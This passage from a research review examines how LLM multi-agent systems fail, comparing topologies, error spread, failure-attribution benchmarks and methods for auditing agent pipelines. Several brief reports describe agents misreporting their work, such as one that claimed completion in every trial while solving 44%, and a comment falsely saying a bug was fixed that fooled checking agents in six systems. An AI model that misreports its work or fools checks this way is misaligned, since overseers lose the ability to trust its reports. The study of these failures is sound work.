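In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues studied errors more directly by making one agent in a system unreliable. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so it would make subtle mistakes. In others they let it work normally and inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents did not know anything was wrong. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts, and the agents used GPT-3.5 or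 GPT-4o, both now old.

| Structure | Systems tested | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a higher-level agent over agents that discuss the work | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Decentralised: agents that all write to each other | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

The order was the same with both models and both ways of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent, which always receives several answers to the same subtask. In MAD, for example, two agents debate a question and a judge decides. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer.

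This explains why the result need not conflict with the finding by Zhou's group that hierarchies do badly when messages are lost. The supervisor in that study had only one source of evidence. In both studies, the system still worked when the deciding agent had good information from another source. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a different part of a report has no second answer to compare each one with, so the 5.5% figure does not apply to it.

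The comparison has other weaknesses. It uses only two systems for each structure, and these also differ in their roles, prompts and number of agents. Self-collaboration and SPP handled only programming, where faulty agents did the most damage. This may have made the linear and decentralised structures look worse. The paper's conclusion also gives larger losses for the hierarchy, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.

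Later work supports the explanation better than the ranking. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams showed the least error amplification in their traces but completed no more tasks than decentralised teams. The explanation also fits the experiments by Jia's group, where the judge that failed had been told to trust the faulty agent instead of checking its answers.

A line of agents can also become robust if agents check the messages. With GPT-3.5, the linear system Self-collaboration scored 76.2 on programming, but only 43.3 when one agent had faulty instructions. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge doubtful work and added an inspector to correct messages in transit. The score rose to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss, with the agents still arranged in a line.

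That recovery probably overstates how well copies of a model correct each other in ordinary use. The researchers planted the errors, and the inspector did not have the instructions that caused them, so the two agents did not share a blind spot. Even planted errors could go undetected. In one example, the agents noticed a bug in some code but accepted the same code after someone added a comment claiming the bug had been corrected, a trick that worked on all six systems.

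Planted errors occasionally improved the results. In one Camel run, a planted error was so obvious that the other agent asked for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older bug that neither agent had mentioned. Logic errors did more damage than syntax errors, which are easier to notice.

### Links that spread errors and corrections

Adding links between agents gives both correct and wrong answers more ways to spread. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave multiple-choice questions to six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles, starting with every agent linked to every other and removing links at random until only a chain remained.

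They took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and recorded whether the group's final answer became wrong. They then took 500 questions that the group had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. Their index of how strongly a single agent affects the result is

index = (1/N) × Σ (flipᵢ / √dᵢ)

N is the number of agents, flipᵢ is 1 if changing agent i's answer switches the group's answer between right and wrong, and dᵢ is the number of links agent i has.

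With wrong answers, the index was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the fully linked group. With right answers, it was 10.5% higher in the fully linked group than in the chain. Accuracy on the questions was highest with a moderate number of links. The index understates how much links matter because it divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links, so the number of switched answers must differ more between dense and sparse groups than the index does.

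Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around unreliable ones. This requires knowing in advance which agents are accurate, and that may change from one question to the next. Two existing methods for choosing links automatically did no better than random networks with a moderate number of links.

The chain resisted errors best in this experiment, whereas the linear systems resisted them worst in Huang and colleagues' experiment, because the agents shared the work differently. Shen's agents all received the original question and could each answer it alone, so an agent in the chain could ignore a bad answer from its neighbour. In a programming team arranged in a line, the tester depends on the coder for the program, and if the coder is faulty, no other agent has written a correct version. Having few links therefore helps when agents duplicate each other's work,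 but it offers little protection when they divide it.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Dense links can also make an error look better supported than it is. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In chain systems such as MetaGPT, the error reached one agent after another, so the share rose in steps.

In the paper's mathematical model, an agent becomes more likely to adopt an error as more of its neighbours repeat it. Suppose an agent accepts a false claim 30% of the time when one colleague makes it. If three colleagues make the claim and each has a separate 30% chance of persuading the agent, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. This increase would be reasonable if the three had found the claim independently, but if two of them copied it from the first, their repetitions add no evidence. Judging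 how strongly agreement supports a claim therefore requires tracing where each agent got its answer.

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) reports that cascade sizes in groups of 8 to 512 agents are heavy-tailed, which means that most are small but a few are enormous. However, these cascades include all coordination, such as delegating a task or revising a claim, and not just errors.

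Their statistics are also not a sound basis for estimating how far an error will spread. The exponent that describes the shape of the distribution is 0.16 lower for a star than for a chain in all 16 combinations of task and event type, and exactly 0.30 lower for a mesh. Separate fits to real runs would vary more than this. Several of the exponents also fall outside the range of 2 to 3 that the paper claims for them.

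### Correction along a chain

A chain can reduce errors if later agents revise earlier answers instead of building on them. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, followed individual claims through 500 chains of two or three agents writing about topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers matched the claims in each answer with those in the next:

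| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrected a false claim | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| The agent made a false claim less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| A false claim survived | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| A false claim got worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| The agent deleted the claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| The agent damaged or removed a true claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
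| The claim changed meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

At both handoffs, agents improved far more false claims than they made worse, and the second handoff seems to have gone better. But the two handoffs involved different models. Each model's average score for hallucination (unsupported or false content) equals the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 appears to have always gone first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The improvement at the last stage could therefore come from the model rather than its position.

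A separate test that varied the order of the models helps to distinguish the two. On a scale from 0 to 1, chains of three ended with a hallucination score of 0.26 to 0.27 when LLaMA came last and 0.33 to 0.34 when GPT-5.3 did, so the choice of final model matters. But GPT-5.3 averaged 0.42 when it went first. It did better when it had other agents' answers to revise, which suggests that some of the correction is real.

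The full chain reduced hallucinations, but it scored 0.769 for factual accuracy, while a single agent scored 0.792. Later agents removed some unsupported claims by cutting material that also included true statements. The paper describes chains of five and seven agents but gives no results for them, so it doesn't show whether longer chains would keep correcting errors or start to remove more true statements than errors.

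### The orchestrator as a single point of failure

A central check does nothing about mistakes in the orchestrator's own understanding of the task. If the orchestrator misreads the request, it writes the misreading into every brief and then judges the results by the same misreading. Return to the ten agents and the check that catches four in five errors, and suppose the orchestrator also misunderstands the job 5% of the time. The probability of failure becomes

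1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.01)^10 = 14%

A perfect check on the subagents would lower this only to 5%. Comparing answers from more subagents would not help either, since they would all have the same wrong brief.

The headline result on faulty agents doesn't measure this risk, because the agent that produced the final output was never the faulty one. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues gave faulty instructions to agents that direct others. In MetaGPT, a faulty product manager lowered the programming score to 22.0, compared with 26.8 for a faulty coder. In Camel, the score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. The faulty directing agent did more damage in both systems, as one would expect, but each difference amounts to only seven or eight of 164 problems. Neither directing agent also combined several agents' results, as an orchestrator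 does, so the test covers only half of the orchestrator's role.

On the web-research benchmark, Kim and colleagues replaced either the orchestrator or its subagents with a weaker model. With OpenAI's models, a weak orchestrator lowered the score by 13 percentage points and weak subagents lowered it by 15. With Google's, the losses were 14 and 19 points. (The paper gives conflicting baselines for Anthropic's models.) A capable orchestrator therefore could not make up for weak subagents, and using cheaper subagents lowered scores at least as much as using a cheaper orchestrator. These differences are small for 100 questions, and average scores don't show how often an orchestrator's mistake misled the whole team.

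## Whether different topologies produce different kinds of failure

Two systems can fail equally often and still need different checks if their topologies produce different kinds of failure. In the most direct test of this idea, Liu and colleagues checked whether the mix of failures differed between topologies in 851 traces from the MAST collection, all labelled with the 14 failure modes.

### The association in 851 traces

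They used a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a table with the counts one would expect if topology made no difference. Suppose a table holds 1,000 failure labels, of which 30% come from layered systems and 20% are verification failures. If the two are unrelated, about 6% of the labels, or 60, should be verification failures in layered systems. With O for the observed count in a cell and E for the expected count, the statistic adds up the gaps over all cells:

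χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

A cell with 90 labels instead of the expected 60 would add 15 to the chi-squared statistic. The study's total was 409.9, with a reported p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰.

The test should have 26 degrees of freedom, not the 39 given in the caption. None of the 851 traces came from a decentralised system, so one row of the table is empty, leaving three topologies and 14 failure modes, or (3 − 1) × (14 − 1) = 26. The caption's figure counts all four topologies, (4 − 1) × (14 − 1) = 39. The reported p-value matches 26, so the error is probably only in the caption.

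A more serious problem is that the test treats each label as a separate observation, but the trace of a run that goes wrong once may have three labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that counting every symptom as a separate failure gives long runs too much weight. The true p-value is therefore larger than the reported one. Even if three labels carried only as much information as one, though, the statistic would be about 137, and chance would still be a very unlikely explanation.

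A tiny p-value doesn't imply a large effect. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1. If the traces averaged two labels each, V would be about 0.35, which is moderate.

### Which failures go with which topology

Liu and colleagues calculated a residual for each cell to find where the differences lie. In its simplest form, this is (O − E) / √E, where O is the observed count and E is the expected count. A value above 2 means a failure is noticeably more common in that topology than expected, although about 2 of the 42 occupied cells would fall outside ±2 by chance.

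| Topology | Source of the traces | More common than expected | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | ChatDev (256) | Withheld information, ignored input | Facts travel only forwards and drop out before the later stages |
| Centralised | Magentic-One (165) | All three verification failures | The orchestrator's idea of correct work drifts away from what its workers are doing |
| Shared pool | MetaGPT (430) | Drifting interpretation | Messages pile up with unclear scope, and later readers reinterpret them |
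| Decentralised | Other datasets only | Role confusion | Agents of equal rank wait for each other or mix up their roles |

The mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The layered pattern depends partly on cases of withheld information, which are very rare. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* found only two in one set of 400 traces. Residuals are unreliable with counts this small. If 0.6 cases are expected by chance and a topology has three, the residual is 3.1.

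The last two rows also have a labelling problem. Liu and colleagues describe modes 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 as role violations, specification violations and inconsistency. In MAST, those numbers stand for conversation resets, failure to ask for clarification and task derailment. The pattern for shared pools still mostly holds, since an agent that doesn't ask for clarification may well drift from the original meaning. But a conversation reset isn't evidence of role confusion. The decentralised pattern also comes from datasets in which the researchers injected most of the faults, so it may reflect their choice of faults.

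The study's main example is the file-transfer program, where a reviewer accepted tests of an unrelated function. The agents shared a message pool, so the tester could have seen the reviewer's original request. The last exchange looks reasonable unless one compares it with that request, which is a good argument for giving a judge information about the topology. But the failures are an ignored message and a bad check, which the table associates with layered and centralised systems, not with shared pools.

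### One framework for each topology

In the main dataset, all layered traces came from ChatDev, all centralised traces from Magentic-One and all shared-pool traces from MetaGPT. These programs also differ in their prompts, roles and stopping rules, so any difference in failures between topologies could be partly or wholly due to those.

The tasks differ too. Magentic-One's traces all come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, whereas ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote software. Verification may fail more often on GAIA because a program is easier to test than an answer from the web. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* found that changing only the benchmark changed the mix of failures. It also compared ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same tasks with the same model, and MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures. That comparison controls for task and model, but the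 two systems differ in much more than topology, and the result changed with a different model.

Even the topology labels are open to dispute. The MAST paper describes MetaGPT as an assembly line, and Huang and colleagues tested it as a linear system in their work on faulty agents. MetaGPT's agents work in sequence but also post to a shared pool, so either a linear or a shared-pool label is reasonable. Moving MetaGPT from the shared-pool group to the layered group would reclassify half of the dataset and leave no shared-pool traces.

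### The 408 traces from a single framework

Liu and colleagues built a second dataset to remove the effect of the framework. They ran all four topologies in one program built with the LangGraph toolkit, with 102 traces for each topology. The log format and the agents' names stayed the same, and only the links between agents and the pattern of repetition changed. The runs used eight models and eight conditions, seven with an injected fault and one without.

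This is close to the right design, but the published results include no table of failures by topology for these traces, no statistical test and no residuals, only a statement that the patterns are "qualitatively consistent" with the main dataset. If the eight conditions were equally common, only about 51 of the 408 runs had no injected fault. That is about 13 per topology, too few to show which failures each topology produces by itself. The group has released the traces, so other researchers could at least publish the missing table.

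For this dataset, the study does report how well software can work out the topology from a trace. This is useful when an auditor has logs but no design documents. The extraction tool replaces the agents' names with placeholders and selects about 4,000 tokens of evidence. A language model then lists up to 24 relations, such as one agent controlling another or reading from a shared store, and cites a passage for each. Ordinary code checks the relations against the passages, and a model assigns the topology from the relations alone.

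| Topology | Correct, main dataset | Correct, single framework |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | 82.4% | 87.3% |
| Centralised | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Shared pool | 99.3% | 56.9% |
| Decentralised | No traces | 72.5% |
| **All** | **93.8%** | **76.5%** |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the tool clearly detects structure even without cues specific to a framework. The large drop for shared pools suggests that it had partly been recognising MetaGPT. The main dataset was also easier because the researchers included a trace only if several sources agreed on its topology, including a vote by language models that had read the trace. In the single-framework dataset, the tool gave no answer for 46 traces and was wrong about 50. An auditor should therefore use the design documents where they exist.

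### Telling a judge the topology

If topology carries information about failures, a model should diagnose traces better when it knows the topology. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking two models to mark which of the 14 failure modes each trace contained, with and without information about its topology. They scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 14 modes, which counts rare modes as much as common ones. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

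| Traces | Judge | Without topology | With topology | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 | 0.177 |
| Main dataset | GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.027 |
| Injected faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 | 0.017 |
| Injected faults | GPT-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.036 |

The small model's score doubled on the main dataset. But besides naming the topology, the judge's instructions described its typical failures and listed how often each of the 14 modes had occurred in it, based on 400 earlier traces.

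Those base rates could raise the score even if topology had no effect on failures. Suppose a failure mode occurs in 60% of traces and the judge hardly ever reports it, so its F1 for that mode is near zero. If the judge learns that the mode is common and starts reporting it in every trace, precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and F1 rises to 0.75, without any better understanding of the traces. In general, reporting a mode every time gives

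F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of traces that contain it. If every mode occurred in 20% of traces, a judge that reported all 14 every time would score 0.33, which is close to the small model's 0.350.

Because each topology in the main dataset comes from one framework, the base rates for "centralised" are also the base rates for Magentic-One. A simple statistical model can score well by relying on such regularities. One that used 17 features, including trace length and a few keywords, scored 0.490, higher than either judge. On a framework it had not seen in training, its score fell to 0.226, and it mostly predicted the two most common failures from its training frameworks.

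The injected faults are a better test because the researchers chose them, which makes natural base rates less useful. The small model's gain shrank from 0.177 to 0.017, as expected if most of it had come from base rates. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the small model gained more because it is worse at inferring structure from a trace. But then it should also have gained more than GPT-5.4 on the injected faults, and it gained less. GPT-5.4's gain of 0.036 fits the base-rate explanation less well and may reflect real information about structure.

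The study describes intermediate versions of the instructions, with only the topology's name, only the base rates, or both, but includes no scores for them. A better control would give the judge the average base rates across all traces, or the base rates for the wrong topology. If the score rose just as much, the improvement would not be due to knowing the topology.

The method may still save money. Using the recovered topology instead of the true one barely lowered the small model's score, from 0.350 to 0.346. A system's topology usually stays the same from run to run, so an auditor has to extract it only once. Liu and colleagues estimate that using the method on 1,000 traces costs about 6% as much as having GPT-5.4 diagnose each one. Its score is slightly lower than GPT-5.4's without topology. But even the best judge scored only 0.399, so an auditor should treat its labels as leads to check.

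### Studies that hold more things constant

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, came closer to isolating the effect of structure. They gave the same 100 prediction-market questions to five arrangements of agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and basic instructions. They wrote down beforehand how they expected each arrangement to fail.

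The study measured two kinds of failure in the agents' forecasts. Calibration error is high when, for example, events the agents call 70% likely happen much more or less often than 70% of the time. Discrimination is low when the agents give similar forecasts for events that happen and events that don't.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, averaged | Moderate error, high discrimination | 0.020 | 0.110 |
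| Debate | Both fall over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Low error, moderate discrimination | 0.025 | 0.112 |
| Line of three agents | Both depend on the first agent | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Agents that revise until they agree | Very low error and discrimination | 0.026 | 0.094 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of the five predictions as correct, which is generous. The agents that had to agree showed the lowest discrimination, as predicted, but also the highest calibration error. The prediction for the line of agents would fit almost any result. The orchestrator's calibration was the opposite of what they expected.

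With only 100 questions, no two arrangements differed significantly in overall accuracy. Distinguishing the arrangement whose agents had to agree from the others would take an estimated 400 to 500 questions, and most of the remaining comparisons would take 1,100 to 2,500. The arrangements also differed in how much computation they used, from about 15,000 to 55,000 tokens per question.

Mazumder and colleagues found clearer differences between topologies. They tested four models in one framework and measured several kinds of failure separately. These are averages over the four models:

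| Topology | How far marked information travelled | Later responses that relied on a planted false claim | Private details that leaked into the next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 76% | 29% | 0.1% |
| Branching tree | 73% | 23% | 8.6% |
| Branches that merge | 54% | 16% | 3.8% |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 100% | 32% | 1.4% |

Layouts that merge branches lost the most information but spread false claims the least, while fully linked groups did the reverse. An agent that merges several messages tends to drop what only one of them contains, whether true or false, which could explain both results. At each handoff, merging layouts lost the marked information 1.6 to 5 times as often as lines did. The differences in lost information and leaks were statistically significant for all four models, but differences in false claims were significant for only one.

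These results only partly match the pattern Liu and colleagues found. Lines did lose information, but merging lost more. Orchestrators merge results, which suggests that centralised systems should lose information too. Mazumder and colleagues also wrote each task for a particular topology, because forcing a task into an unsuitable one could itself cause failures. They balanced the tasks by subject and complexity, but the tasks still differed across topologies.

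Zhou and colleagues kept the task, the model and the fault the same in their experiments on communication faults. Adding a second path for evidence removed most of the visible failures but hardly any of the silent ones, so silent failures made up a larger share of those that remained. This is good evidence that structure can affect the kind of failure, but only for faults that the researchers injected.

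Limits on what each agent can see may also rule out some failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and keep their contexts private. Its taxonomy has no counterpart to three MAST modes (lost conversation history, conversation resets and step repetition) because these modes presuppose a shared process. That reasoning seems too strong for step repetition, since an agent with a private context can still redo its own work.

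### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would run the same tasks through all four topologies in one framework, with the same models, tools and role descriptions and no injected faults. It would need several kinds of task, because a topology's effect depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, centralised teams did far better than a single agent on financial analysis but 19% worse on command-line tasks. A single-agent baseline would show which failures occur without handoffs.

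The researchers would state in advance which failures they expect from each topology, and count only the first failure in each run so that long runs don't dominate the counts. Annotators should not know the topology, but this is difficult to hide because software can recover it from three quarters of traces. Automatic checks would help, such as marking a fact at the start and testing whether it reaches the final answer.

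Researchers would also have to confirm that the agents used the structure they were given, since an orchestrator that never delegates is effectively a single agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including a run only if its trace shows the intended coordination, and setting that rule before the experiment starts. But some topologies may fail this check more often than others, so researchers should also report results for all runs.

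The experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 200 failed runs per topology to distinguish a failure mode that accounts for 20% of failures in one topology from one that accounts for 10% in another, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% significance level. For a rare mode such as information withholding, distinguishing 2% from 1% would require about 2,300 failed runs per topology.

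## What the evidence implies for auditing agent pipelines

An auditor of a failed run needs to identify from the trace which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. Identifying the agent is usually easier than identifying the step, because a run may have five agents and fifty steps. It is also less useful, because a developer who knows only that the orchestrator failed still has to read everything the orchestrator did.

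### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, along with Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The models tested are now old, but accuracy is still lower for steps than for agents.

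In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied the same methods to 184 of these runs. When GPT-4o read a whole trace at once, it picked the right step less often than a random guess would. In one run, the agents had to find a figure in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon, and a badly worded search at step 3 sent them the wrong way. GPT-4o instead picked a later symptom of that mistake, an attempt to read a file, where the log contained an error message.

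Ge and colleagues' own method runs the failed task another 20 times and looks for steps that go with failure. A standard score for this, borrowed from software debugging, is

score = ½ × (a / F + a / (a + s))

where F is the number of failed runs, a is the number of failed runs that contain the step, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose 12 of 21 runs fail. A search that appears in 9 failed runs and 1 successful one scores ½ × (9/12 + 9/10), or about 0.83. Opening a file, which appears in 6 failed runs and 5 successful ones, scores 0.52. The full method also adjusts for how often each agent acts and repeats itself. It takes about 105 minutes per failure, and it requires a system that can safely repeat the task. A pipeline that emails customers would need a test copy first.

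In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) went through 170 failed runs by hand and marked the first failure from which each run did not recover. Their software derives rules from the tool definitions, any written policy and the trace so far, and gives a model judge a list of violations. In one case, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, and the software showed that the number was wrong by recounting them from the tool's output.

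The annotators found 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, nearly seven per run, so finding a mistake is much easier than finding the decisive one. AgentRx sometimes picks a symptom instead of the cause. In one run, the orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, but the judge picked a blocked request that came much later.

The largest benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), has 12,326 failed runs. Each replays a successful run up to the point where a failure was injected, so the right answer is certain. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on the text traces from *Who&When Pro* and on the original *Who&When*. Its own method passes the trace through an open-weight model and trains a small network to recognise the decisive step from that model's internal activity.

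| Traces | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Random guess | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Who&When | GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 51.9% | 10.4% |
| Who&When | Ge and colleagues, 20 reruns | 57.6% | 29.4% |
| Who&When | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 41.6% |
| Magentic-One | Barke and colleagues | 71.2% | 36.4% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | Barke and colleagues | 82.5% | 82.5% |
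| *Who&When Pro*, text | Random guess | Not reported | 25.7% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text | GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | Not reported | 63.6% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 91.4% |

The high scores come from easier conditions. Flash runs have a median of three steps. Jin and colleagues' method scored 91.4% after training on other traces from the same benchmark, so it may have learned to recognise how that benchmark injects failures. On the original Who&When, with separate training data, it found the right step 41.6% of the time. In long runs that failed naturally, an auditor should expect a tool to name the right step less than half the time.

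Some of the errors may be in the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks treat attribution as rigid labelling, although experts can reasonably disagree about the cause of a failure. Barke and colleagues found that one Who&When label marked a mistake the orchestrator had later recovered from.

The traces can also lack the evidence an auditor needs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks record what agents wrote but omit the inputs and context they worked from. If a coder breaks a rule, the output alone doesn't show whether the coder ignored the rule or never received it, so the developer can't tell whether to fix the coder or the brief. Pipelines should therefore log each agent's full input.

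### Listing dependencies and finding the gaps

Auditors can examine a pipeline's structure before anything fails by reviewing the briefs and the paths between agents, whereas attribution starts only after a failure.

Suppose a company wants to let customers reschedule appointments online. A planner reads the request and the company's policy, which allows changes up to 24 hours before an appointment, and writes briefs for two coders and a tester. Coder A writes the server program and coder B writes the web page. Both send their code to the tester and a reviewer. The tester also sends the reviewer a report. The reviewer, which has fixed instructions and no brief from the planner, approves or rejects the work. The pipeline has eight handoffs.

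The auditor lists the choices that two agents must make alike and checks whether the same decision reaches both contexts:

| Choice | Agents | Does the same decision reach both? |
|---|---|---|
| Names and inputs of the server's functions | A and B | Yes |
| Time zone of appointment times | A and B | No |
| What happens if someone else takes the slot first | A and B | No |
| How late a customer can reschedule | A and tester | No, only A's brief gives the rule |
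| Which tests must pass before approval | Tester and reviewer | Yes |

Congruence is 2/5, or 0.4. Two of the three gaps lie between the coders, who exchange no messages, so an auditor who sampled only handoffs would never look there.

The best evidence for this step is an experiment by Mediratta and colleagues in which pairs of coding agents did far better when each also had the other's request than when they could only exchange messages. An audit should therefore not count a communication channel alone as coverage. Evidence from human teams is less encouraging, since Mauerer and colleagues found no link between missing communication and bugs in 25 open-source projects.

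The list will also be incomplete, as the experts' list was at Pratt & Whitney. Traces can help fill it in. If two agents keep changing the same file or asking about the same value, they probably share a dependency that belongs on the list.

Most gaps of this kind are easy to close. For example, the planner can write "all times are in UTC" in both briefs. Chacón Sartori's merging experiment showed that waiting for a clash and reporting it works less well. A report that the two halves use different time zones doesn't settle which one is right.

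### Counting summaries and finding single paths

Next, the auditor traces each important source to the final decision and counts the summaries it passes through. The 24-hour rule passes through two summaries, the planner's brief for the tester and the tester's report, before it reaches the reviewer. The raw test output passes through one.

If each summary keeps a fact with probability r, the fact's chance of surviving k summaries is r^k. Measured values of r vary widely. At the 89% that Liu found for correct facts in notes between game-playing agents, a fact survives two summaries 79% of the time. At He's estimate of 57.1% for search results, it survives 33% of the time. The number of summaries is therefore better for ranking sources than for predicting losses. It also doesn't account for facts that survive in a weaker form, such as "24 hours" becoming "reasonable notice". For a rule this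 important, the simplest remedy is to give the reviewer the policy itself.

The auditor then looks for information that can reach an agent by only one route. The policy and the user's request reach the other agents only through the planner, and the test results reach the reviewer only through the tester's report. The code is less likely to be lost, because the coders send it to both the tester and the reviewer.

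A second path can protect against such losses, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiments it made almost no difference when the fault came before the paths split. In the appointment pipeline, a second route from the planner to the tester would not help if the planner had misread the policy. Likewise, a bug in coder A's program would reach the reviewer along both routes. An auditor who counts paths can see where the pipeline could lose information, but learns little about whether the information is right.

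### Injecting faults and checking what arrives

The auditor can now inject faults at the single paths and see what happens, for example by deleting a failed test from the tester's report or changing "24 hours" to "2 hours" in the tester's brief. Quiet faults like these deserve more effort than missing messages because Zhou and colleagues found that they are much more likely to cause silent failures. Each experiment also needs matching runs without a fault, because the pipeline will sometimes fail anyway.

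A few successful tests prove little. If the reviewer catches all n injected faults, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 tests the reviewer could still be missing up to 26% of such faults, and after 30 tests up to 9.5%. Injection also can't show how often the planner or tester would make these mistakes unprompted, so auditors need ordinary traces to measure that.

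The last step is to check evidence before the reviewer accepts it. Ordinary code could confirm that a report contains a result for every required test and that its totals match the test log. AgentRx generates rules like these. Giving its judge the list of violations raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on customer-service runs, but by at most a few points on Magentic-One runs.

A failed check must be able to stop the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the system carries on. An auditor can test whether a check is an effective gate by making it fail on purpose.

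When a check fails, the reviewer needs fresh evidence. If the tester left a failed test out of its report, resending the report repeats the omission, but rerunning the tests produces a new result. In Zhou and colleagues' targeted forum tests, every protected run with a fault collected its evidence again, and 88.9% of them then used the new evidence, while the rest still failed.

New evidence helps only if it comes from a point before the error. Suppose the tester's brief wrongly said "2 hours" and the tester wrote its tests to match. The reviewer could rerun those tests any number of times and get the same wrong approval. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to check the policy itself.

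### Errors inside successful runs

In Zhou and colleagues' targeted test, every two-path run succeeded, with or without evidence checks. But in 97.2% of the runs without checks, an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Many teams judge a pipeline by how often the final result is right, and by that measure the checks made no difference.

The researchers injected faults into every run of that test, so 97.2% is not a normal error rate. But the main experiment also had 1,457 runs that succeeded even though a fault had demonstrably changed what the agents did or believed. A similar fault could make a later run fail if its outcome depends on the part that went wrong.

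Checking final results is also a slow way to detect rare problems. Suppose the tester's report omits something important in 5% of runs, and one in ten of those omissions makes the product fail, so the product fails in 0.5% of runs. An auditor who looked at 200 finished products would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all. The tester's reports from those 200 runs would contain about ten omissions.

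An agent's own statement that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them. Auditors should still record final results, because otherwise they can't tell which intermediate errors do harm.

### Dividing forty checks

Suppose the auditor of the appointment pipeline can afford 40 checks, each of which means running the pipeline once and examining one place closely. Before using any of them, the auditor adds the three missing decisions to the briefs. The checks could then go here:

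| Place | Checks | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The two coders' programs, running together | 12 | Reschedules across time zones, and has two customers choose the same slot |
| The planner's brief for the tester | 10 | Removes or changes the 24-hour rule |
| The tester's report to the reviewer | 10 | Removes a failed test or marks it as passed |
| The other six handoffs, chosen at random | 8 | Compares what the agent received with what it needed |

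If the auditor spread the checks evenly over the eight handoffs, each handoff would get five and the combined programs, where two of the three gaps were, would get none. The 12 checks on the combined programs are still worthwhile after the auditor repairs the briefs, because an agent can ignore an instruction. In Khatua and colleagues' study of failed pairs, agents often carried on as if they had never received their partner's message.

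The exact numbers are a judgement, and no experiment supports choosing 12 over 15. The random checks protect against errors in the list of dependencies. If the auditor keeps finding faults in places considered safe, the list is probably wrong.

Reviewers' time will limit most audits. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per trace, so reading 40 complete traces would take about 15 hours. Examining one handoff and its inputs should be quicker. Automatic diagnosis is much cheaper, at $0.18 per trace for one version of AgentRx. It could help choose which traces a person reads.

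### What official guidance recommends

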